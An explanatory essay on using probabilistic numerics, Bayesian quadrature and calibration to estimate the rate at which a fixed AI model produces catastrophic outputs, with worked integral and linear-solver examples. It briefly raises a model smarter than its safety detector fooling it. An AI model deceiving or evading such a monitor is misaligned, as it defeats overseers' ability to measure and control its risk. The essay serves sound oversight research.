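# Estimating an AI system's behavior as calibrated inference about a computation

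## What it means to be uncertain about a deterministic computation

Probabilistic numerics is the study of numerical methods that return a probability distribution for the answer to a deterministic problem, not only a single estimate. For example, a probabilistic integration routine returns an estimate of the integral and the probability that the true value lies within any given distance of it. Most work in the field concerns integrals, linear equations, differential equations and optimization.

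A trained AI model poses a problem of the same kind. Once training ends, the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) no longer change, so the model is a fixed computation. How often it misbehaves on a given set of inputs is then a definite number, but finding that number usually takes more computation than the people overseeing the model can do. They have to decide how worried to be after looking at some outputs and perhaps understanding some of the internals. It is an open question whether probabilistic numerics can supply the rules for that reasoning.

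### The overseer's problem

A compact statement of the problem comes from ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a post by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. A model M turns an input x into an output. Inputs come from a probability distribution D, which stands for the situations of interest. A detector C reads each output and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. The overseer wants the average

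$$p = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[C(M(x))],$$

which is the chance that an input from D leads to a catastrophe.

ARC wants to use this number in training, by searching for a distribution D that makes p large while adjusting M to make p small. The post names two main obstacles. A model smarter than the detector could fool it, and nobody knows how to compute p efficiently enough. Putting a probability distribution on p doesn't help with the first obstacle, because if C is wrong, p is the wrong number however well we estimate it. We are concerned here with the second obstacle, so we take C as given.

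Nothing about p is random. Suppose the inputs are strings of 100 bits, about twelve characters of text, all equally likely. Then p is the number of strings that lead to a catastrophe, divided by 2^100. Anyone could find it by running every string through the model, which at a billion strings a second would take about 40 trillion years. (A chatbot that picks its words partly at random fits the same description if one counts the random seed as part of the input.)

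The usual approach is Monte Carlo sampling, which draws n inputs at random from D, runs the model on each, and averages the resulting values of C(M(x)). The typical error of this average is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of C(M(x)) over D. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, and one more correct decimal digit takes a hundred times as many. This rule holds for almost any computation, which is why Monte Carlo sampling is widely used.

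Estimating p by sampling works badly for rare events. If p is one in a million and we draw a million samples, the typical error is also about one in a million, as large as p itself. In 37% of such experiments, no catastrophe occurs. The estimate of p is then zero, and so is the textbook error bar, because the formula for σ uses the observed average in place of p. An overseer who took that error bar literally would be certain that the model is safe.

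Understanding the computation can make p much easier to estimate, as a toy example from ARC shows. Suppose C returns 1 only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. Then p is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating p by sampling catastrophes directly would take around 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million in total.

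The structural argument gives such a low p only because it treats the three conditions as independent. If they always occurred together, p would be one in a million, a trillion times larger. An overseer might be 99% sure that the conditions are independent and give the remaining 1% to their always occurring together. Averaged over the two possibilities, the chance of a catastrophe is then about one in a hundred million, ten billion times the structural argument's figure, and almost all of it comes from the 1%. A single best estimate of p hides this, which is the main reason to want a distribution.

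### Giving a fixed number a probability

A probability can describe incomplete knowledge of a fixed number. This is the sense in which p has a 5% chance of exceeding some threshold, though the claim can seem odd because p isn't random. In *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations*, Hennig, Osborne and Girolami (2015) distinguish aleatory from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing itself, as with a die about to land. Epistemic uncertainty comes only from missing information, as with a die that has landed under a cup. Probability theory covers both. Their own example is the integral of exp(−sin²(3x) − x²) over an interval. A computer can evaluate this function at almost any point in nanoseconds, but the integral has no simple closed form. Someone who has evaluated the function at ten points knows something about the integral, and a probability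 distribution can express how much.

A prior is the distribution that a reasoner holds before examining anything. A posterior is the prior updated on what the reasoner finds, using the rule of conditional probability. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains the answer with 95% probability according to the posterior.

Suppose an overseer runs a model on 1,000 random inputs and finds no catastrophe. If the prior spread p evenly between 0 and 1, the posterior has a 95% credible interval from zero to about 0.3%. This is more sensible than an error bar of zero, but the result depends heavily on the prior. Suppose a second overseer sees the same 1,000 clean runs but started with a 50% probability that the model never misbehaves on D, and spread the other 50% evenly as before. This overseer ends up 99.9% sure that p is exactly zero. Both overseers did the arithmetic correctly and disagree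 only because their priors differ. Another few thousand clean runs would not settle which prior was right.

Both overseers put their prior directly on p. Probabilistic numerics usually uses a prior over functions, which is a probability distribution over which function the computation implements. Here, that function takes x to C(M(x)). Each possible function has its own average, so a distribution over functions implies a distribution over p. With a prior over functions, a result at one input can also provide information about other inputs. If similar inputs tend to give similar results under the prior, one evaluation reduces uncertainty about the results at nearby inputs. The most common choice is a Gaussian process, under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal.

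Monte Carlo sampling makes no use of such links. Oates and Sullivan (2019), in *A Modern Retrospective on Probabilistic Numerics*, point out that the Monte Carlo average uses the function's values but ignores where they were sampled. *Bayesian Quadrature* (Mahsereci and Karvonen, 2026) surveys the method of putting a Gaussian process prior on an integrand. According to the survey, Monte Carlo needs essentially no assumptions but converges very slowly, while a good prior gives fast convergence and reliable error bars. Those error bars come from the prior, so they differ in kind from the sample variance computed in Monte Carlo.

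Oates and Sullivan also formally define a probabilistic numerical method. The definition uses an unknown object u, a quantity of interest Q(u), and an information operator Y, which maps u to the data the reasoner gets. A method consists of Y and a rule that turns a prior on u and the data Y(u) into a distribution for Q(u). The method is Bayesian if its output is exactly what conditioning the prior on the data would give. In the overseer's case, u is the function from x to C(M(x)), Q(u) is its average p, and Y(u) is the set of results at the inputs tried so far. This mapping is an inference from comparing the two set-ups, and neither ARC's post nor the retrospective makes it.

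The overseer has the model's weights, and the weights, C and D together determine p, so strictly speaking the overseer lacks only computation, not information. The same is true of the integral above, whose formula is known. Quadrature (the numerical computation of integrals) ignores the formula and treats the function as unknown except at the points evaluated so far. This loses little for a smooth curve, but for a neural network it discards the weights, the one thing an overseer has that an outside tester lacks. A version suited to oversight would need an information operator that covers facts about the inside of the computation, such as the independence of three conditions, and a prior that determines what those facts imply.

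### Where the idea came from

Oates and Sullivan trace the approach to Henri Poincaré. In 1896 he considered a function written as a power series with independent, normally distributed coefficients, and asked for its probable value at a new point given its values at n others. In modern terms, he used a Gaussian prior over functions. The arrival of the first computers turned attention to rounding errors. John von Neumann and Herman Goldstine wrote in 1947 that these errors are fully determined by the inputs, but so complicated that "we best treat them as random variables". Around 1960 Al'bert Sul'din, in Kazan, derived a classical integration rule by minimizing the average error over random functions. By 1972 Mike Larkin, who worked at the UK Atomic Energy Authority and later in Canada, had taken the decisive step of proposing that the output of the computation should itself be a probability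 distribution. Few people noticed, and the idea would have had little practical use on the computers of the day.

Persi Diaconis in 1988 and Anthony O'Hagan in 1991 revived the idea for integrals, partly rediscovering Larkin's work, and John Skilling extended it to differential equations in 1992. The work remained scattered until 2015, when Hennig and colleagues published what they described as a "call to arms" for numerical methods that return uncertainties. Their reasons were practical. Existing software already estimates its own errors, but only informally, mainly to decide when to stop, and the next program in a chain of computations can't use such an estimate as it could a probability distribution. By 2019 the field had firm mathematical definitions but, by Oates and Sullivan's account, only one widespread success, the Bayesian methods for global optimization that were already used in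 commercial software.

### Calibration

A method that attaches probabilities to its answers ought to be right as often as it claims. Cockayne, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Testing whether a Learning Procedure is Calibrated*, define this for any procedure that takes in a prior and some data and returns a distribution. Their definition describes an imaginary experiment:

1. Draw a true value θ from the prior.
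2. Generate the data that this value gives rise to.
3. Run the procedure on the data and obtain its distribution for θ.
4. Note the quantile of θ in that distribution, meaning the share of the probability that lies below θ.

The procedure is strongly calibrated if, over many repetitions, these quantiles spread uniformly between 0 and 1. When θ has many components, the same must hold for every suitable one-number summary of it. Uniform quantiles mean that a 95% credible interval contains the truth 95% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. An overconfident procedure reports intervals that are too narrow, so the truth falls in the tails too often and the quantiles cluster near 0 and 1. If the procedure is underconfident, they cluster in the middle.

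Cockayne and colleagues then give two results about what calibration can achieve. The first is that correct Bayesian inference is strongly calibrated to its own prior. Among all the repetitions that produce the same data, the true values follow the posterior by definition, and a random draw from a continuous distribution has a uniformly distributed quantile within it. The result extends to a reasoner who conditions on only a summary of the data. Partial analysis therefore makes the intervals wider but leaves them calibrated, provided the reasoner conditions correctly on whatever was looked at.

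The second result is that a procedure that ignores the data and always returns the prior is also strongly calibrated. Suppose that in some population of models, one in ten has a rate of catastrophe above one in a million. An overseer who gives each model a ten percent chance of exceeding that rate, without running any of them, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which model to deploy. To be useful, the distributions also have to be narrow. Cockayne and colleagues mention a common formula among forecasters, which is to make distributions as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

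The bigger difficulty for oversight is step 1, which assumes that the truth is drawn from the prior, because GPT-5 was not drawn from a Gaussian process. The theorem guarantees calibrated error bars on average over models that the prior would generate, and Cockayne and colleagues warn that even a slight misspecification can destroy calibration. The classical approach is meant to avoid the prior by holding the truth fixed and considering how often the intervals would cover it if the data were collected again. Cockayne and colleagues note that no procedure can be expected to achieve the stated coverage in general. Repeated sampling also hardly makes sense for a deterministic computation run on inputs chosen in advance, since a second run would give the same data and the same interval, which either contains p or does not. To call the overseer's 95% intervals calibrated, one has to name a population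 of problems over which they contain the truth 95% of the time and give some reason to think that the model being evaluated belongs to it.

### Applications to AI models so far

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI models, mostly to save money on testing. The most direct example is *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind. It treats a model's failure score as an unknown function of the input, puts a Gaussian process prior on that function, and computes a posterior for the average score. It learns the prior from other models' results, on the assumption that models tend to fail on the same questions, and picks each new test input to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible. Several of its benchmarks concern safety, and there a model fails when its judgement of some content differs from the human safety label. On one of these, ToxicChat, the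 best-performing variants used 1% of the items to estimate Gemini 2.5 Flash's failure rate to within 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, compared with 6.4 for random sampling.

These gains depend on the prior. When Huang and colleagues built the prior from models unlike the one under test, the error grew by up to a factor of 100. They address this by grouping models by past behaviour and giving no estimate when the group is too small. This is sensible for benchmark scores but harder to rely on for catastrophes, where the worry is that a model will fail in a way no earlier model did.

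Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues (2026), in *BayesAME*, use a similar prior and stop testing once the estimate has settled and the 95% credible interval for the full benchmark score is narrow enough. They treat the score more literally as a fixed unknown number than ProEval does. ProEval estimates the average of the hidden abilities behind the scores, and Cordero Encinar and colleagues object that the resulting estimate can stay far from the real score even after much of the benchmark has been run. In their own method, the uncertainty concerns only the untried items and falls to zero when none are left, as epistemic uncertainty about a finite computation should. However, the main experiments in both papers measure how far the estimates fall from the truth rather than how often the intervals contain it, so they provide little evidence about calibration.

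*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) takes a related approach to models whose answers vary from run to run, computing a posterior for each prompt's pass rate. On a set of harmful requests, the estimated probability was 0.9 that the model handled at least one of them safely less than 2% of the time. A single run through the set cannot distinguish such a frequent failure from an occasional lapse.

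All three have a distribution over the answer but treat the model as a black box, making no use of its weights. ARC's programme does use the weights. A newer ARC post, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes a hoped-for pipeline that would detect structure as training adds it to a model, turn that structure into advice for an estimator, and use the estimator to predict the model's behaviour. But the estimator, as *Competing with sampling* defines it, returns a single number, not a distribution. UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods*, one of the research areas of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, lists Bayesian methods and the estimation of rare dangerous behaviours side by side. No published work appears to have combined the two to give a calibrated distribution for a model's rate of catastrophe, based on a partial analysis of its weights.

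## An integral estimated from a few function values

The integral of a function of one variable is a good first case, because we can do every step by hand and then check the stated uncertainty against the real error. The unknown number is

$$I = \int_0^1 f(x)\,dx,$$

which is the average of f over the interval. It plays the role of the overseer's p, with inputs spread uniformly over [0, 1]. The reasoner evaluates f at N points and has to form an opinion about I from those N values.

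*Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (2025) describes Bayesian quadrature in four steps: put a prior on functions, evaluate f at the chosen points, condition the prior on the results, and integrate.

### From a prior on f to a distribution for the integral

With a Gaussian process prior, the last two steps are linear algebra. A Gaussian process has a mean, which we set to zero everywhere, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the prior covariance between f(x) and f(x′). If the kernel is large whenever x and x′ are close, the prior favours functions that take similar values at nearby points.

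Let **y** hold the N observed values. Let K be the N×N matrix of covariances k(xᵢ, xⱼ) between observed points, and let **k**(x) list the covariances between a new point x and the observed ones. Conditioning on **y** gives another Gaussian process, with mean and covariance

$$m(x) = \mathbf{k}(x)^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad c(x,x') = k(x,x') - \mathbf{k}(x)^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x').$$

The mean passes through every observed value. The variance c(x, x) is zero at the observed points and positive between them. Statisticians call this method Gaussian process regression.

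An integral is a limit of weighted sums, and a weighted sum of jointly normal variables is normal, so the posterior for I is a normal distribution. Its mean and variance are

$$\hat I = \mathbf{z}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad V = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 k(x,x')\,dx\,dx' - \mathbf{z}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{z},$$

where zᵢ is the integral of k(x, xᵢ) over x. The estimate is a weighted sum of the observed values, as in any textbook integration rule. The weights K⁻¹**z** depend on where the points lie, so two points that nearly coincide get little more weight together than one of them would get alone.

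### The trapezoidal rule

Brownian motion is the simplest useful prior. It is a random path that starts at zero, with independent normal increments whose variance equals the length of the step. Its kernel is k(x, x′) = min(x, x′).

Suppose we evaluate f only at x = 1. Then K = 1 and z = 1/2, so the estimate is f(1)/2, the area under a straight line from the origin to the observed value. The double integral of the kernel is 1/3, so V = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12.

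With more points, the same thing happens in each gap. Once we know a Brownian path at both ends of a gap, its expected course in between is a straight line, so the posterior mean joins the dots. The area under it is the trapezoidal rule, the classical rule that Sul'din had derived from average errors. The path's departures from the line add a variance of h³/12 for a gap of width h. These departures are independent from one gap to the next, so the variances add up, and for N equal gaps

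$$V = N \cdot \frac{1}{12}\left(\frac{1}{N}\right)^3 = \frac{1}{12N^2}.$$

For f(x) = x² and four steps, the observed values at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 are 0.0625, 0.25, 0.5625 and 1. The trapezoidal rule gives 0.344, and the true value of the integral is 0.333. The stated standard deviation is 1/√192, or 0.072, so the 95% credible interval runs from about 0.20 to 0.49, and the true value is well inside it.

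### Fitting the scale of the prior

Four evaluations at these points would give 0.072 for any function, not just x², because the formula for V contains the kernel and the positions of the points but not **y**. This is a property of normal distributions. When we learn the value of one of two jointly normal variables, our expectation for the other shifts by an amount that depends on that value, but its variance shrinks by an amount that doesn't. The prior already fixes how much a function typically changes between two points, so after that only the distances between the points matter.

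With a fixed kernel, the variance doesn't depend on the function's values, so we can plan the evaluations before making any. For a close relative of the Brownian prior, Hennig and colleagues note that an evenly spaced grid minimizes the variance. But an error bar that is the same for a flat function and a wildly varying one isn't much use. Mahsereci and Karvonen say it is essential to estimate the kernel from the data if the variance is to measure the integral's uncertainty.

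The usual first step is to multiply the kernel by an unknown σ² and fit it. The factor cancels out of the estimate and multiplies V. Maximum likelihood picks the σ that would have made the observed values most probable, which is

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{\mathbf{y}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{y}}{N}.$$

For the Brownian prior with equal steps, σ̂² is the sum of the squared increments. The increments of x² are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, and their squares add up to 0.328. So σ̂ is 0.573, and the stated standard deviation drops from 0.072 to 0.041.

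The actual error, 0.0104, is a quarter of the stated standard deviation. This alone is weak evidence of underconfidence, since a calibrated normal distribution would produce an error this small about one time in five. But the gap widens as the number of steps, N, grows. The error of the trapezoidal rule on x² is exactly 1/(6N²), while the fitted standard deviation shrinks more slowly, like 1/(3N^1.5). With 100 steps the error is a twentieth of the standard deviation, and with 10,000 steps it is a two-hundredth. The method is underconfident because it models the function as a Brownian path, which is jagged at every scale, while x² is smooth.

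### Four zeros

Suppose we use the same four points to integrate sin²(4πx). This function rises from 0 to 1 and falls back four times, and it is zero at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. All four observed values are therefore zero, and so are the increments, which makes the fitted scale zero. The method estimates the integral as 0 with a standard deviation of 0, but the correct value is 0.5.

| Integrand | Steps | Estimate | True value | Stated deviation, σ = 1 | Stated deviation, σ fitted |
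|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 4 | 0.344 | 0.333 | 0.072 | 0.041 |
| x² | 100 | 0.33335 | 0.33333 | 0.0029 | 0.00033 |
| sin²(4πx) | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.096 | 0.102 |
| sin²(4πx) | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.072 | 0 |
| sin²(4πx) | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.058 | 0.054 |

Three or five steps would have given exactly the right answer with a reasonable error bar. One, two and four steps all give zero, so a program that kept doubling the number of steps until the estimate settled would stop at four and report success. This can happen because the grid is evenly spaced, as the prior implies it should be. Leaving σ at 1 hardly helps, because the true integral is then 6.9 standard deviations from the estimate, and the posterior probability of an integral of 0.5 or more is about two in a trillion.

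There is a neat way to see what went wrong. For a function that starts at zero, define its norm ‖f‖ as the square root of the integral of f′(x)², which is large if the function is steep. This is the norm that belongs to the Brownian kernel, and every kernel has one. For any function with a finite norm,

$$|I - \hat I| \le \|f\|\,\sqrt{V}.$$

The standard deviation at unit scale is also the worst possible error among functions of norm 1. The norm of x² is 1.15, which allows an error of up to 0.083. The norm of sin²(4πx) is 8.9, which allows an error of up to 0.64, and the actual error of 0.5 is within that bound. An overseer who knew the norm ‖f‖ would have an interval guaranteed to contain the integral, but ‖f‖ depends on the whole function.

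The fitted scale σ̂ is a biased stand-in for the norm. Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues (2020) point out in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation* that σ̂ equals the norm of the posterior mean divided by √N. The posterior mean has the smallest norm of all the functions that pass through the data. If the data are four zeros, the posterior mean is zero everywhere, so σ̂ is zero too.

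Averaging over σ instead of picking the best value doesn't necessarily fix this. With the standard uninformative prior on σ, the posterior variance is still proportional to **y**ᵀK⁻¹**y**, which is zero. An informative prior gives the interval a nonzero width. If we give σ² a prior worth one earlier observation at unit scale (a scaled inverse chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom), the 95% interval after four zeros is 0 ± 0.083. That width comes entirely from the scale we chose for the prior, and the interval still misses 0.5 by a wide margin.

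If an evaluator has seen no failures, so that C(M(x)) was 0 at every input tried, the formulas give p = 0 with no uncertainty for any zero-mean Gaussian process with a fitted scale, whatever its kernel. Karvonen and colleagues don't discuss AI models, so this is an inference from the formulas. The textbook Monte Carlo error bar gives the same false certainty after a run with no failures, and putting a prior on functions doesn't remove it.

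### How wrong a fitted interval can become

Karvonen and colleagues study what happens to the fitted intervals as the number of points grows. They fix one function and follow the ratio of the actual error to the stated standard deviation,

$$S_N = \frac{|I - \hat I_N|}{\hat\sigma_N\sqrt{V_N}}.$$

If S_N grows without limit, the model is asymptotically overconfident for that function. The truth eventually falls outside the credible interval at every stated level, even 99.99%, and stays outside. If S_N shrinks to zero, the model is asymptotically underconfident, and even a 1% interval eventually contains the truth every time. They call the case in between asymptotic honesty, where the interval and the error shrink at the same rate. They warn that this weak property doesn't make the intervals trustworthy at any particular N. These definitions concern a single function, whereas calibration is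 about a population.

Their main result is that fitting the scale leaves the model at worst "slowly" overconfident, meaning that S_N grows no faster than √N. The first version of the theorem requires that f have a finite norm under the kernel, and that some fixed point where f is not zero belong to every set of points from some N onward. The proof uses the inequality above, which bounds S_N by ‖f‖/σ̂. Here σ̂ is the norm of the posterior mean divided by √N, and that norm is at least the norm of the smallest-norm function through the one nonzero value.

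The second condition excludes the case of all zeros. For sin²(4πx) on repeatedly doubled grids, it holds from eight steps on, because the function equals 1 at x = 1/8. The theorem then applies, but it does not cover the four-step grid. For the overseer, this means the guarantee starts only when the evaluator has found a failure. The first condition is also a problem, because a detector that returns only 0 or 1 gives a function with jumps, which has no finite norm under the Brownian kernel.

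A second theorem covers functions too rough to have a finite norm. It applies to kernels with a definite smoothness α, roughly the number of derivatives a function must have for its norm to be finite. The function must have smoothness exactly β, no greater than α, and must vanish near the edge of the domain. The points must cover the domain evenly. In one dimension β must be at least 1, which again excludes jumps. Under these conditions S_N grows no faster than √N times a power of log N.

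With σ held fixed, the corresponding bound in d dimensions is N^((α−β)/d). If the prior expects three derivatives and the function has one, that allows intervals on the order of 10,000 times too narrow after 100 evaluations, compared with about ten times for a fitted scale. Fitting the scale helps, but the √N bound still reaches 1,000 after a million evaluations, and a 95% interval 1,000 times too narrow almost never contains the true value.

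The bound may be pessimistic. Karvonen and colleagues integrated six functions of different roughness with up to 256 points, using a prior smoother than Brownian motion. The intervals for the two roughest functions appeared to become overconfident, though more slowly than √N, and the intervals for some of the smoother functions looked well calibrated. A sufficiently smooth function makes the model underconfident. For a strictly convex function such as x² under the Brownian prior, S_N shrinks at exactly the rate 1/√N, which matches the table.

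Karvonen and colleagues analyse only the kernel's scale. In practice people also fit its length-scale, which controls how quickly the correlation between two points fades with distance, and no comparable theorem covers that case. One could widen every interval by a factor of √N to be safe, but Karvonen and colleagues doubt that this has a statistical justification.

### Which functions the intervals are calibrated for

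The intervals are calibrated over functions drawn from the prior, by the general theorem on Bayesian inference. Functions drawn from the Brownian prior with σ = 1 are continuous but have no derivative anywhere, unlike x² and sin²(4πx), which are smooth.

Hennig and colleagues show how changing the population of functions affects a prior's error estimates. They integrated their smooth example, exp(−sin²(3x) − x²), and a rough function drawn from the prior behind the trapezoidal rule, each under two priors. On the rough function, the trapezoidal prior gave perfectly calibrated error estimates, while a prior that assumes very smooth functions gave strongly overconfident ones. On the smooth function, the smooth prior converged much faster and its error estimates shrank in step with the real error, while the trapezoidal prior's did not. Neither prior is better in general, and a few function values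 may not be enough to tell which population a function came from.

Some priors are worse than these. Mahsereci and Karvonen show that assuming f is a polynomial with no more coefficients than there are points can yield Gaussian quadrature, a standard high-accuracy rule. Under this assumption the data determine f completely, so the stated variance is zero for every integrand, polynomial or not.

Weiland, Karvonen and Hennig (2026), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Quadrature*, measured how often fitted intervals contain the true integral. Their method is for functions that are rough in some places and smooth in others. It splits the domain wherever a single kernel fits badly, fits a separate kernel to each piece, and recombines the pieces. To test calibration, they drew 200 functions from a process with rough edges and a smooth centre, so that they knew both the true integral and the true structure.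 They evaluated each function 400 times.

Standard Bayesian quadrature, with one kernel fitted to the whole domain, produced nominal 95% intervals that contained the true integral 92% of the time. The hierarchical method's intervals contained it 90% of the time and were 3.3 times narrower in the one trial the paper shows as representative. With 200 trials, the sampling error on these percentages is about 1.5 points, so the hierarchical method's shortfall from 95% is clearly real and the standard method's is borderline.

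The average results look good, but in four of the 200 trials the hierarchical method's error exceeded four stated standard deviations, which should happen about once in 16,000 trials. Weiland and colleagues trace all four to splits that landed slightly in the wrong place. In one further trial, standard Bayesian quadrature returned a standard deviation of exactly zero. These were favourable conditions, with hundreds of evaluations in one dimension and functions built from pieces of the kind the method assumes. A method that is right 90% of the time and occasionally wrong by many standard deviations is poorly suited to estimating the chance of a catastrophe, because most of the risk may lie in those few cases.

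Another approach is to require coverage with f held fixed, as classical statistics does. *Scalable Bayesian Quadrature via Operator-Adapted Features* (2026) proves a theorem of this kind for evaluations with random noise. The theorem requires that the integration rule's systematic error be negligible next to the error from noise, and that the posterior standard deviation match the spread of the estimate over repeated draws of the noise. It does not apply to a deterministic function, because without noise the whole error is systematic.

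### O'Hagan's objection to Monte Carlo

Monte Carlo sampling instead obtains coverage for a fixed function by choosing the points at random. In *Monte Carlo is Fundamentally Unsound* (1987), the statistician Anthony O'Hagan objected mainly that the average ignores where the points lie. If two draws land on the same point, the average counts that value twice, although the second evaluation of a deterministic function adds no information.

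A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose we integrate x² with four random points, and they happen to fall at 0.80, 0.81, 0.85 and 0.90. The Monte Carlo estimate is 0.707 with a standard error of 0.039, more than nine standard errors from the truth. Anyone who looks at the positions can see that we know nothing about the left four-fifths of the interval. The Brownian prior with a fitted scale turns the same four values into an estimate of 0.409 with a standard deviation of 0.093, less than one standard deviation from the truth. (It helps that the prior starts at zero, as x² does.)

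In defense of sampling, all four points land above 0.8 only once in 625 attempts on average. Monte Carlo intervals are meant to contain the integral at their stated rate over repeated draws of the points, so some draws can be visibly bad. In return, we need no prior. The guarantee holds for any fixed function with finite variance, given enough samples, and we know the distribution of the points because we drew them ourselves. Bayesian quadrature intervals are meant to achieve their stated rate for fixed points over repeated draws of the function, but we didn't draw the function, so we have to assume a distribution for it.

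Random points also protect against the grid's failure on sin²(4πx). The chance that four random points all give values below 0.01 is about one in 60,000. Bayesian quadrature can use random points too, which gives it the same protection while still using their positions. Neither method is safe if f is nonzero only on a tiny part of the domain, as with a rare catastrophe, because random points will probably miss that part too.

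I think O'Hagan is right about a single set of points in one dimension, where positions carry a lot of information.

In many dimensions that information becomes much harder to use. A grid with ten points along each axis needs a million points in six dimensions. The convergence theorems that Mahsereci and Karvonen collect apply only to functions with smoothness α greater than d/2, where d is the number of dimensions. For these functions the error shrinks like N^(−α/d), which is faster than Monte Carlo's 1/√N, but in 100 dimensions they need more than 50 derivatives. The constants in front of these rates also tend to grow with the dimension, and solving for the weights takes time proportional to N³. Mahsereci and Karvonen conclude that, apart from some special cases, Bayesian quadrature is not currently a serious competitor to Monte Carlo in high dimensions.

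The two methods also agree in a limiting case. Suppose we estimate the prior's mean from the data instead of setting it to zero, and the length-scale is so short compared with the distances between the points that, under the prior, each value gives almost no information about the others. Mahsereci and Karvonen show that every weight then approaches 1/N, so the Bayesian estimate approaches the plain average. The Bayesian calculation therefore also ignores the positions when they carry no information. For a language model, whether they carry any depends on the prior we adopt for the network's outputs.

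## A linear system solved only part of the way

For the integral, we could choose every evaluation point in advance, because the stated variance didn't depend on the function's values. But good numerical software usually uses the results so far to decide what to compute next, and so does anyone auditing an AI model. We can see how this affects the error bars by looking at linear systems.

Solving a linear system means finding the vector x\* that satisfies Ax\* = b, where A is a known d×d matrix and b is a known vector. Exact methods take time proportional to d³ for a general matrix, which is too slow when d is large. Iterative methods start from a guess, improve it step by step, and can stop early. A and b determine x\*, so any remaining uncertainty about x\* comes from unfinished computation.

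### Pushing a distribution through a solver

Richardson's method is one of the simplest iterative methods. Its update is

$$x_m = x_{m-1} + \omega\,(b - A x_{m-1}),$$

where ω is a step size and the bracket, called the residual, measures how badly the current guess fails the equations. Cockayne, Ipsen and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Iterative Methods for Linear Systems*, replace the starting guess with a probability distribution over guesses and apply the update to the whole distribution. They call the result a probabilistic iterative method.

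A one-dimensional example is the system 2θ = y, with starting distribution N(0, 1) and step size 0.25. The update turns a guess x into x + 0.25(y − 2x), which is halfway between x and θ. Each step therefore halves both the error and the standard deviation. After m steps the distribution has mean θ(1 − 2⁻ᵐ) and standard deviation 2⁻ᵐ, so the solution θ is always |θ| standard deviations from the mean. If θ comes from N(0, 1), the 95% interval contains it 95% of the time, however many steps we take.

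Now suppose y = 6, so that θ = 3. The estimates are 0, 1.5, 2.25, 2.625 and so on, with standard deviations 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. After ten steps the 95% interval runs from 2.9952 to 2.9990, and the truth is still three standard deviations out. More computation shrinks the interval but never corrects a bad starting distribution. (A Bayesian who conditioned on y = 6 would be certain that θ = 3, so these distributions are not posteriors.)

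The same argument works in any number of dimensions. Suppose an update multiplies the guess by a matrix G, adds a vector, and leaves the true solution x\* unchanged. Then it also multiplies the error by G, and it turns a starting distribution N(x₀, Σ₀) into one with covariance GΣ₀Gᵀ. If x\* comes from the starting distribution, the initial error has covariance Σ₀, so the new error has covariance GΣ₀Gᵀ, which matches the updated distribution. *Affine Tracing* (Hegde, Pförtner and Cockayne, 2026) proves calibration for all methods of this form, including those whose update changes from step to step. The proof requires that G not depend on x\*.

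Calibration of this kind is easy to get. With a step size of 1.5 in the scalar example, each step doubles both the error and the standard deviation, so the method stays perfectly calibrated while it moves away from the answer. The output may also put probability on solutions that the starting distribution ruled out, as Cockayne and colleagues warn. For instance, suppose we know that θ is positive and its true value is 1. A step size of 0.75 still moves a starting guess of 5 to −1.

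### Directions that depend on the answer

Cockayne, Oates and colleagues (2018), in *A Bayesian Conjugate-Gradient Method*, put a normal prior N(x₀, Σ₀) on the solution and condition it on data. For any vector s, called a search direction, we can compute sᵀb, which equals sᵀAx\* and so gives one linear fact about the solution. Conditioning on m such facts works as it did for the integral, with sᵀb in place of a function value, and gives a normal posterior with covariance Σₘ. Measured relative to the prior, the total variance falls from d, the dimension of the solution, to d − m.

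The conjugate gradient method is a standard solver that chooses its directions well. Its first direction is the initial residual, and each later one is the current residual, adjusted so that it doesn't repeat earlier directions. With the prior covariance Σ₀ = A⁻¹, the posterior mean equals the conjugate gradient estimate, whose error shrinks geometrically. But the residuals are computed from b = Ax\*, so the directions depend on the unknown solution x\*. BayesCG combines these directions with the conditioning formulas, even though the formulas assume that the directions were fixed without looking at b.

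As an extreme example, let A be the identity matrix, with 100 unknowns and independent standard normal priors. The first direction is then b, which is the solution itself, so one step gives exactly the right answer. But the total variance under the formula for Σ₁ is still 99 out of the original 100, because the formula conditions only on the number sᵀb and ignores the fact that the solution has no component at right angles to the direction.

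In *Statistical Properties of the Probabilistic Numeric Linear Solver BayesCG* (2022), Reid, Ipsen and colleagues measured the miscalibration on a standard test matrix with 1,806 unknowns. They drew many solutions from N(0, A⁻¹) and compared the average squared error, in a norm weighted by A, with the value the posterior implied.

| Steps | Random directions: actual / stated | BayesCG, prior A⁻¹: actual / stated | BayesCG, approximate Krylov prior: actual / stated |
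|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,780 / 1,800 | 51.8 / 1,800 | 57.2 / 53.9 |
| 100 | 1,690 / 1,710 | 0.574 / 1,710 | 0.517 / 0.467 |
| 300 | 1,510 / 1,510 | 0.0000036 / 1,610 | 0.0000034 / 0.0000033 |

With the prior A⁻¹, BayesCG is underconfident. Its stated uncertainty, compared with the error rather than the squared error, is about 6 times too large after 10 steps, 55 times after 100 and 21,000 times after 300. Random search directions give well-calibrated uncertainty, but 84% of the initial squared error remains after 300 steps. Hegde and colleagues call this the calibration-convergence tradeoff.

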